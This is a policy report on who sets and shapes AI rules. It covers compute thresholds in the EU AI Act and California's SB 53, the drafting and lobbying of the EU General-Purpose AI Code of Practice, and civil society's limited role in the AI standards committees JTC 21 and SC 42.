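The report compares four things a threshold could measure: the size of the developer, the cost of training, what the model can do, and how widely people use it. It recommends choosing the measure that fits the law's purpose. It treats compute as a kind of cost, and says compute should never be the only measure and works best as a first filter that costs little to apply. It also warns against ordinary measures of company size, because small companies can build influential models.

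The legislature followed only some of this advice. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model by training compute alone, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This revenue test protects start-ups, but the report had warned about tests based on company size.

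By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how easily it can do so, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The report had proposed nearly the same three criteria. The department must also align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

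SB 53 requires the department to consider input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The list does not name consumer groups, rights groups or unions. The word "including" means the department can still consider their input, but the statute does not explicitly require it to.

The department only makes recommendations. To change the threshold, the legislature has to pass a bill, which goes through public committee hearings before it reaches the governor. Any group can send a letter or testify, and legislators have to vote in public. This is slower than a delegated act, but it gives a small group more chances to be heard. The governor can still veto a bill that passes, as happened with SB 1047.

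Neither the EU nor California gives people who comment on a threshold access to unreleased models, so a rights group that wants to argue about the risks of models just below a threshold has to rely on published results or test models that are already available. Neither pays commenters for their time, though the EU pays scientific panel members who take on particular tasks.

### Who experts think should decide

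*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked directly who should set these thresholds. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation made up mostly of wealthy democracies, began the project with several partners. Its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* invited comments from July to October 2024, and its *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes both the consultation and an accompanying expert survey as the OECD's own work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the results in August 2025. Schuett, Choi and colleagues are affiliated with the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

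The survey went to 379 experts, 268 from the OECD's AI network and 111 researchers from outside it, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any of them. About 21% of those who gave their sector worked in civil society, close to the private sector's share.

The public consultation asked six open questions and drew 45 participants, three of whom had also taken the survey. People had to log in to comment, and the OECD advertised the consultation on its website, by email and on LinkedIn. It probably reached few people who did not already follow AI policy.

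| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academia, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts clearly rejected leaving thresholds to companies but only mildly opposed governments acting alone. They also wanted input from civil society organisations (1.28), slightly more than from AI companies (1.12) and much more than from the general public (0.66). Some participants doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much.

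The support for panels calls for some caution because most of the invitations went to people in an expert network that advises the OECD, who may well think highly of expert panels. The statements on who should set thresholds also didn't specify who would choose the panel's members or what would happen when they disagreed. The EU and California both ask for advice on their thresholds but leave the decision to public authorities rather than a mixed panel.

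Private-sector respondents to the survey leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for further scrutiny (average −0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). These averages match what 12 private-sector answers and 33 others would produce, so the gap may reflect the answers of very few people. Respondents agreed more broadly that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

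### The argument over compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds at length, but they call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for risk. They argue that compute is available early, easy to calculate, and hard to manipulate, because a developer who cuts it will usually end up with a weaker model. It also rises with the cost of training, so small developers mostly stay below the threshold.

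Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk and that any fixed threshold will soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds. The EU's threshold mainly determines which models get closer scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny should determine which safeguards they need. This is a good answer to the complaint that one number cannot determine the right safeguards, but a weaker answer to the worry that dangerous models below the threshold may never be scrutinized.

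#### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, which is below the EU's threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency among the developments that undermine compute thresholds, along with reinforcement learning and *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

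Researchers can estimate how fast efficiency improves, but that estimate alone does not determine whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold. It should fall if the aim is to catch every model that can do what worried lawmakers in 2023, and rise if the aim is to watch the few most capable models of the day. Heim and Koessler put growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. At that pace, the gap between the European and Californian thresholds represents only about 20 months of growth.

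The AI Act supports both aims. It calls for a threshold that reflects the state of the art, which suits the second aim, but it gives algorithmic improvements as a reason for an update, which suits the first. The Commission will have to choose between them, and the French and German concern about burdens on local firms bears on that choice. Engineers can tell the Commission how many more companies a given threshold would cover, but not how much safety is worth giving up to spare them.

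#### Computing after training

Models can also give better answers by working longer on each question. This uses computing power at *inference*, when someone runs the finished model, and the training total doesn't include it. Bommasani and colleagues list the shift towards inference among recent developments that make compute thresholds less reliable.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only selects models for testing, and that testers can then give a model as much time as they like and measure how much better it gets at tasks such as breaking into computer networks as spending rises from $10 to $10,000 per attempt. Many criminals can afford a small budget, while a test with a budget of millions is mostly relevant to attacks by foreign governments. Choosing which budget should count for the law is therefore a judgement about which attackers the public wants protection from.

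In the EU, the scientific panel could raise an alert about a model that was trained with little compute but becomes dangerous when it runs for a long time. California's SB 53 has no similar way to cover a model below its compute threshold.

#### Different kinds of models

A single compute threshold also treats very different models alike. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models that work with text, images, video or biological data need very different amounts of computing. A video generator might exceed the threshold without being able to help anyone make a weapon, while a much smaller model trained on genetic sequences might be able to.

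One solution is to set separate thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Testing can show whether models above the lower threshold are dangerous, but not which fields should have their own threshold or how many harmless research models a government should be willing to burden to catch one dangerous model.

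#### How many people use a model

Training compute also doesn't directly measure how many people a model affects. The Joint Research Centre has proposed counting users as another indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. In the OECD's consultation, 14 of the 45 participants suggested thresholds based on how widely and in what setting people use a model. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider this when it designates a model, and treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact.

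A threshold based on user numbers would apply too late to require safeguards during training, because a company can count users only after release. But user numbers may matter more than compute to unions and consumer groups. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that screens millions of job applications could harm workers more than a far larger model that few people use. Whether a law on frontier models should cover that harm depends on the law's purpose.

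Civil society groups can also contribute evidence to these arguments. If a nonprofit found serious hazards in an openly available model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that would be a reason not to raise the EU's threshold. The scientific panel could respond to such a finding without waiting for a delegated act.

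## The European Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

A provider whose model crosses the EU's 10²⁵ threshold must evaluate it and reduce its systemic risks, but the AI Act says little about how. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 appointed experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part. The companies that develop the models had two advantages over other participants. They met the drafters in separate workshops, and they could refuse to sign the code, which is voluntary and would be of little use without them.

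### Different roles for providers and everyone else

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not include codes of practice for general-purpose models, and neither did the later positions of the Parliament and the Council. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding these models to untested norms and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. The EU institutions then added codes of practice to the Act during closed negotiations.

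Article 56 of the Act puts the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, in charge of getting codes written. The office may invite providers to "participate in the drawing-up" of a code. Civil society organisations, academics, other businesses and independent experts "may support the process". The article does not entitle a rights group to a vote, a place in drafting meetings or a reasoned reply to its comments.

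A provider can sign the code to demonstrate compliance, though signing does not create the presumption of compliance that comes with an officially cited standard. Providers still have considerable incentives to sign. The Commission has said that it will mostly check whether signatories keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign has to show compliance by other adequate means and can expect more requests for information. If the drafting had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules.

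### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office invited applications on 30 July 2024. Only those who signed up by 25 August could attend the opening meeting, according to the European Commission (2024). Groups therefore had less than four weeks in the middle of summer to respond. Civil society organisations had to be present in the EU and show a legitimate interest. Providers needed existing or planned operations in the EU, while academics needed only relevant expertise.

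A consultation that closed in September drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary online on 30 September, then divided into four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should manage it internally.

The AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs who led these groups and wrote the text. It selected them for expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests, and did not pay them. They included Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the California report. Most were affiliated with institutions outside the EU. All signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from revealing details of the drafting until July 2030 without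 the AI Office's written approval.

| Date | Text | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages | Measures for providers and a list of systemic risks |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages | Performance indicators, and a split between mandatory and optional risks |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, in four documents | 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk; no performance indicators |
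| 10 July 2025 | Final code | Separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

After each draft, participants could comment in working group meetings or in writing. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. In their opening statement, the chairs credited this feedback with "substantial changes" but did not say which comments led to which changes. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

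Providers had an extra stage in each round. The European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says they joined dedicated workshops with the chairs because they were the code's "main addressees". The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, so providers could discuss the code's contents with the drafters before anyone else had a text to comment on.

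There are good arguments for such meetings. Providers know how their models work, they alone have to carry out the commitments, and Article 56 gives them a larger role than other participants. Other groups could also ask the chairs for a private meeting, but companies at the workshops did not have to ask, and they could hear how the drafters reacted to their competitors' arguments as well as their own.

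### Access to the drafters

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, gives the fullest account of who got access. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics, and the investigation is openly critical. They published it in April 2025, after the third draft of the code but before the final version. It is based on interviews with insiders and an analysis of lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Several interviewees were anonymous, but others spoke under their own names, and readers can compare the investigation's claims about wording with the published drafts.

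According to the investigation, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. A reported list of those invited to the provider workshops included just over 30 companies, 15 of them American. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. Sources told the investigators that the organisers had promised to share minutes of the workshops with them but did not. This conflicts with the Commission's description, which promised transparency about these discussions.

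The plenaries and working group meetings gave everyone else much less opportunity to contribute. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meeting. They sent in questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. A group with an unusual concern therefore needed allies to vote for its question, but it had no full list of participants in which to find them. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, wrote down the names on the screen and looked people up afterwards.

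Deadlines made this harder. Participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had received it. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning. Participants had 19 days to comment on it, and the part on safety and security alone was 61 pages long. Working group meetings began the week after publication. Many civil society groups relied on one or two people to follow everything. The European Writers' Council complained to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure".

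The technical content added to the burden. To comment usefully on the safety chapter, a group had to judge whether a proposed test would detect a dangerous capability and whether a company could work around the test. Short deadlines left little time to consult academics or agree on a joint response.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own, and they got one after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19, the organisers told them that only minor changes were possible by then. Reporters Without Borders had already walked out. Other groups stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, even though their presence might help legitimise a text they disliked.

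Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the Commission denied that companies had better access. The Commission's own page shows that providers had meetings with the drafters that others did not, so the denial is hard to accept if "access" means time with the people writing the text. The denial is more plausible if "access" means only that every registered participant could read the drafts and answer the surveys.

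### Why the number of participants says little

Industry representatives, by contrast, argued that providers were only about 4% of the participants and should have had a larger role. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. The Commission answered that providers had their workshops in addition to their places in the plenary.

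The percentage depends on what one counts, since slightly more than 30 companies are about 3% of 1,000 participants but about 8% of 400 organisations. The chairs decided what to write, and participants did not vote. A 4% share would have been a serious handicap in a vote, but in this process it is more useful to ask how well each participant could persuade the chairs.

If a plenary and a provider workshop each lasted two hours and speaking time were divided equally, each of 1,000 people in the plenary would have about seven seconds, while each of 32 companies in the workshop would have almost four minutes. Adding 500 civil society participants to the plenary would reduce the providers' share of total participants, but each provider would still have almost four minutes in the workshop, and each person in the plenary would have less than five seconds.

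The figures also do not show the leverage companies had because they could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and expected the drafters to concede enough to get them. Civil society groups could not make a comparable threat because only providers could sign.

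Companies also had support outside the process. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. In February 2025, President Trump had threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies. A government letter can matter more to the Commission than hundreds of survey responses, even though it does not add to the number of industry participants.

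The labels in such a count are also debatable. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warns of overly prescriptive rules and describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society". Most of the chairs were academics. Anyone who counts them as civil society will conclude that civil society wrote the code, but a trade union whose representatives could not unmute themselves in a plenary will disagree.

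This access does not prove that companies got what they wanted, because a participant can have excellent access and still lose the argument. The drafts are better evidence of whether they did.

### What changed in the text

#### Illegal discrimination

The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, along with others such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The second draft kept large-scale illegal discrimination on the mandatory list but created a weaker category of additional risks that providers could consider. In their confidential papers for the member states, Google and Microsoft both argued for moving discrimination into that category. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, they used identical wording.

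Under the third draft, a provider now had to examine the risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable. In an open letter, civil society groups protested against the optional treatment of fundamental rights, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern".

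The final code did not put discrimination back on the mandatory list, which covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But signatories must also use a structured process to look for other systemic risks. The broad types they have to consider include risks to fundamental rights, with non-discrimination among the examples. The critics therefore recovered some of what they had lost, although a provider can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

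The order of events is consistent with successful lobbying, and the identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or used the same source. Alternatively, the drafters may have concluded that the law did not allow them to keep discrimination on the list. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler model can discriminate against job applicants. A note from the AI Office in the second draft had already pointed to this definition and suggested that the list of risks might belong in official guidelines instead.

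Both explanations predict the same change, so the drafts alone cannot show which is right. Minutes of the provider workshops or an account from the chairs might, but the chairs are bound by confidentiality. In December 2025 a researcher asked the Commission for lists of participants, workshop minutes and survey responses. Two months later the Commission asked the researcher to cut the request to 15 documents. It attached some documents to its later replies.

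#### Performance indicators

The second draft's commitments came with key performance indicators, which were specific measures of whether a company had kept them. The third draft removed all the indicators, and the chairs warned participants not to expect them in the final version. The chairs said they had sharpened the commitments on reporting instead.

The deletion of the indicators was a loss for civil society. If a company promised to test its models thoroughly, an indicator could give the number of tests or the share of serious findings the company had fixed, and outsiders could use those figures to compare companies. A report to the AI Office helps officials, but it helps a rights group only if the company or the office publishes it. Companies had complained about prescriptive rules, and Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The chairs presented the deletion as part of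 a general simplification, and no public document links it to a particular request.

#### Outside evaluators

The third draft required providers to obtain an independent external assessment of a model with systemic risk before placing it on the market, unless they could show that the model was sufficiently safe. A nonprofit representative told the investigators that the technology industry had pushed back against external evaluation, but much less than against the copyright rules.

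The final code kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A provider can do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If only a few organisations count as qualified and all of them are busy, a provider can release a model that no outsider has tested and still comply with the code. Nonprofit testers therefore have a strong interest in how the AI Office defines "qualified".

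In the third draft, each provider sets acceptance criteria in advance, compares the results of its risk analysis with them, and uses the comparison to decide whether to go ahead. The final code keeps this arrangement almost unchanged. The provider is therefore the first to decide how much danger the public should accept, subject to the AI Office's supervision. An evaluator who finds that a model is more dangerous than its developer believed may still have no say over the developer's acceptance criteria.

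### Critics on both sides

The code moved only partly towards industry. The law firm Freshfields' overview of the first draft, *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), found obligations that were not in the AI Act. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the third draft also went beyond the Act, and that the drafting process conflicted with the procedural requirements of European law. On that view, the Commission should not have approved the draft unamended. When the final version appeared, the technology industry association CCIA Europe issued a statement, *AI Act* (2025), still complaining of a "disproportionate burden" on providers.

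These objections are some evidence that companies did not dictate the text, but a lobby group has a reason to complain about whatever remains, even after winning most of its demands. The provisions companies fought hardest are more informative, and copyright seems to have been the main one. The second draft would have required providers to carry out "due diligence" on other people's datasets, and the third replaced this with "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about them.

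The last stage is the hardest to reconstruct. Participants commented on the third draft in March 2025, and the chairs then prepared the final version without publishing a fourth draft. The Code missed the Act's deadline of 2 May. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. The final text appeared on 10 July. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published assessments finding it adequate on 1 August, one day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

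The chairs wrote the text, the providers chose whether to sign it, and the AI Office and the Board decided whether it was good enough to demonstrate compliance, so no single group controlled the process. There was no formal vote, so a rights group that lost an argument could not look up who had opposed it.

### The complaint about the consultants

The Commission also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help run the process. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

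Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had links to companies that the code would cover. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and named it a partner of the year in 2024. Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft among others, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS had large technology companies among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can contribute to its research priorities.

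Whoever summarises the comments can influence what the drafters learn from them. If 300 people send in ten pages each, the drafters have 3,000 pages to read and may rely on the summary for much of it. A summary might record only that "some stakeholders" had concerns about discrimination, and leave out the evidence they supplied. The investigation did not show that the contractors distorted anything. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could still be a problem politically and democratically. He also thought it important to know whether the contractors had told the Commission about their ties, and whether the Commission had checked them.

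In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Kroet reported that their complaint concerned Wavestone and Intellera. It relied on the Commission's tender, which ruled out contractors with conflicts of interest that might harm their work. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had not responded to their earlier criticism.

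The complaint has apparently not led to any public finding. In the spring of 2026, Anjinho described three current inquiries into AI in the EU administration, listed in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None was about the consultants. By then the code had been in use for months, so even a finding in the groups' favour would have come too late to change who summarised the comments. In any case, the Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy.

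### The signatories' taskforce

By September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was not on the list.

The code leaves open many questions about what its commitments require, such as how much monitoring after release is enough. Providers now discuss these questions in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the taskforce first met at the end of January 2026 and that its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

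The Signatory Taskforce is open to companies that have signed the code, and most have joined. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) describes its rules. The AI Office must call at least one meeting a year and can call more, on its own initiative or at the members' request. It publishes a rulebook with a list of members, registers the meetings and issues short summaries, but may leave out commercially confidential information. This is more disclosure than many informal venues offer. An outsider can find out who belongs to the group and roughly what it discussed, though probably not which company argued for what.

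The Taskforce can also give the AI Office input on guidance documents. Civil society groups can still comment when the office holds a formal public consultation, but Taskforce members can raise a practical difficulty at a meeting and hear the office's first reaction. A rights group answering a consultation usually has to guess which points are still open.

The group has met much more often than its rules require. Its fourth meeting was on 17 July 2026, less than six months after the first. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the meeting covered how information about the use of released models could help providers find risks that earlier tests had missed, as well as the web crawlers that collect training data. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) adds that signatories must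 help copyright holders learn about these crawlers, including whether they follow instructions not to copy a site.

The meeting also dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety policies. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model that can help people break into computer networks until it has strong safeguards, and a competitor then releases a similar model with weak ones. A marginal-risk clause would let the first company release its own model early, on the grounds that attackers already have what they need and the release would add little danger.

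The reasoning can be sound for one company and still produce a bad result for everyone. A second model gives attackers another option if the first company fixes its safeguards, and each release with weak safeguards makes the next one easier to justify. The AI Office told the meeting that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Deciding what counts as exceptional partly means judging how much risk the public should bear because of a competitor's behaviour. Consumer groups and unions might have views on that, but they have no seats at the meetings where signatories discuss it with the regulator.

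Civil society groups can take part if invited. The Taskforce may gather the views of outside parties, although the rules Werner describes give those parties no right to be heard. A group can also send evidence to the scientific panel or raise the subject in the Advisory Forum, but neither gives it access to the discussion among signatories.

Changing the code is harder than issuing guidance about it. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code appears to excuse providers, in some circumstances, from keeping information on energy use that the AI Act requires. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole and could not amend it. The complaint then went to European Ombudsman Anjinho, who opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). She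 asked the Commission to address the energy question and to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, 2026).

If the Commission is right about its powers, even a clear mistake has to wait for a revision, which binds only the companies that sign it. The AI Office is expected to review the code at least every two years, so a review would be due by the summer of 2027. Article 56 would again let civil society "support the process", but it does not require working groups, plenaries or a separate civil society workshop. The AI Office may well use much the same procedure again, as it did for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. At its present pace, the Taskforce will have met about ten times by summer 2027, and its members will know from those meetings which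 commitments the AI Office is willing to reconsider.

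## European and international technical standards bodies

Formal technical standards, unlike the European code of practice, go through a published procedure that ends in a vote. Civil society groups can speak at most stages, but only national standards bodies can vote. Two committees do most of the standards work on AI. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC writes European standards. Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes international standards, some of which Europe adopts.

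### From first draft to approval

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, transparency and human oversight. These standards are supposed to add detail to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. For example, the Act requires the remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights to be "acceptable" but does not define how much risk is acceptable.

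Experts draft standards in JTC 21's five working groups, where they represent themselves or their employers, not their countries. They work by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. A rights group can therefore delay a clause by continuing to object and giving its reasons. But the working group's convenor judges whether consensus exists, and may decide that one organisation's objection does not prevent it.

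A finished draft goes to public enquiry, usually for 12 weeks. Each country's standards body collects comments, consults a *mirror committee* (a national group that follows the European committee's work), and votes on the draft. The working group then deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again on the final text. Larger countries' votes carry more weight. Since a 2022 change in EU law, only national bodies from the European Economic Area can decide on standards that the Commission has requested.

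| Stage | Who decides | What a civil society group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Working draft | Experts in the working group, by consensus | Propose text and object, if it has a seat |
| National position | The mirror committee, by consensus | Help to decide how its country votes, if it is a member |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, by vote | Comment, but not vote |
| Final vote | National standards bodies | Lobby them, but not vote |
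| Citation in the Official Journal | The European Commission | Send the Commission its objections |

Outsiders see little of this work before the enquiry. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says members can read the minutes and the list of participants online, but data protection and copyright prevent wider publication. It adds that anyone interested can apply to take part through their national body. Groups that join still can't speak freely about what they learn, because the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attended a meeting. One nonprofit expert waited nine months for access to documents.

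Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* reports that the complaint covered the balance of interests and the secrecy of the membership and minutes. After a 14-month inquiry, the Ombudsman announced on 27 November that it had asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had earlier argued that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies and that it does not interfere in how they work. But it decides what to request from them and whether to cite the result, so it has some leverage over their procedures.

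### The international committee

SC 42 works in a similar way, with working groups, national delegations and ballots. It has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*

Each participating country has one vote. Under ISO and IEC rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of participating countries' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, so 11 of 40 voting countries can block a draft, but if ten of the 40 abstain, eight can. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that countries in the Global South often abstain because they take less part in the work. These abstentions give more weight to the countries that vote, and to any company with staff on several of those countries' national committees.

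A vote against a draft standard counts only if it comes with technical reasons. A country that thinks a standard would allow unjust treatment must therefore state its objection in technical terms.

European groups have to follow international standards work because much of it is later adopted in Europe. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to prioritize international standards that meet European legal and market needs. According to a 2023 report cited in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts.

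The most serious dispute was about ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI. Large American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use it for the AI Act's requirements on quality management, according to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, objected that 42001 is about organisations and their processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products.

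The two texts also define "risk" differently. ISO defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an organisation's objectives can include profit. In the AI Act, risk means possible harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert feared that companies could use the ISO definition to weigh people's rights against business opportunities.

JTC 21 eventually agreed to write its own standard, going through 42001 line by line and departing from it where necessary. The argument delayed this work by more than a year. Critics of the international text got what they wanted, but the Commission, which decides whether to cite the finished standard, had also said that 42001 did not match the law. Its objections may therefore have mattered more than civil society's.

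### Organisations with a seat but no vote

The EU's law on standardisation, Regulation 1025/2012, requires European standards bodies to encourage and facilitate participation by people their standards might affect. Under Annex III, the EU funds one organisation for each of four interests: ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, ECOS for the environment, and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms.

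These organisations can take part in European committees without going through a national delegation. They can read drafts, propose wording and argue for it, but cannot vote. Their European seats do not automatically admit them to ISO and IEC committees. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said working at both levels would take twice the resources.

EU funding makes this work possible but often covers too little of it. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, described attending meetings and combining everyone's feedback as a full-time job. Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025), which summarises an official review of the Regulation, notes that taking part is still costly for experts and applying for funding and reporting on it have become more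 expensive.

Groups that work on disability, children's rights or discrimination do not fit neatly into any of the four categories, but some take part anyway. The Commission named the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit among the participants in AI standards. It also funds experts through the StandICT.eu programme and other grants. For people without a seat, ETUC helps produce a newsletter on the committees' work, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness reviews the newsletter, which went to more than 250 people by email in February 2025.

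On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation, and the Parliament and the Council now have to consider the proposal. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. It would also add transparency requirements and try to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four.

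Faster drafting could make wider participation harder. ANEC supports limited amendments but warns that speed must not weaken inclusiveness (CEN-CENELEC, *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*). Before the proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation, ECOS (2025) had asked for civil society to participate equally. SBS, which represents small firms, welcomes the proposal's aims in its *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) but also calls for stronger representation.

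### Who is in the room

Nobody outside the committees has a full list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people, most by searching LinkedIn for mentions of the committee and a few through other online material.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
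| Other | 29 | 20% |

The investigators could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told them that the real list had more than 200 names. If the total was 200, the search missed 57 people. Depending on who those people were, corporations and consultancies could have made up from 39% to 68% of the committee, and civil society from 7% to 35%. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a good reason to advertise that they help write its standards, so there is a bias in who mentions the committee online, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect one.

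The main finding still holds, because the Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority. The Commission defended this as natural for highly technical standards, and said there were clearly more civil society experts than in the committees for other safety laws.

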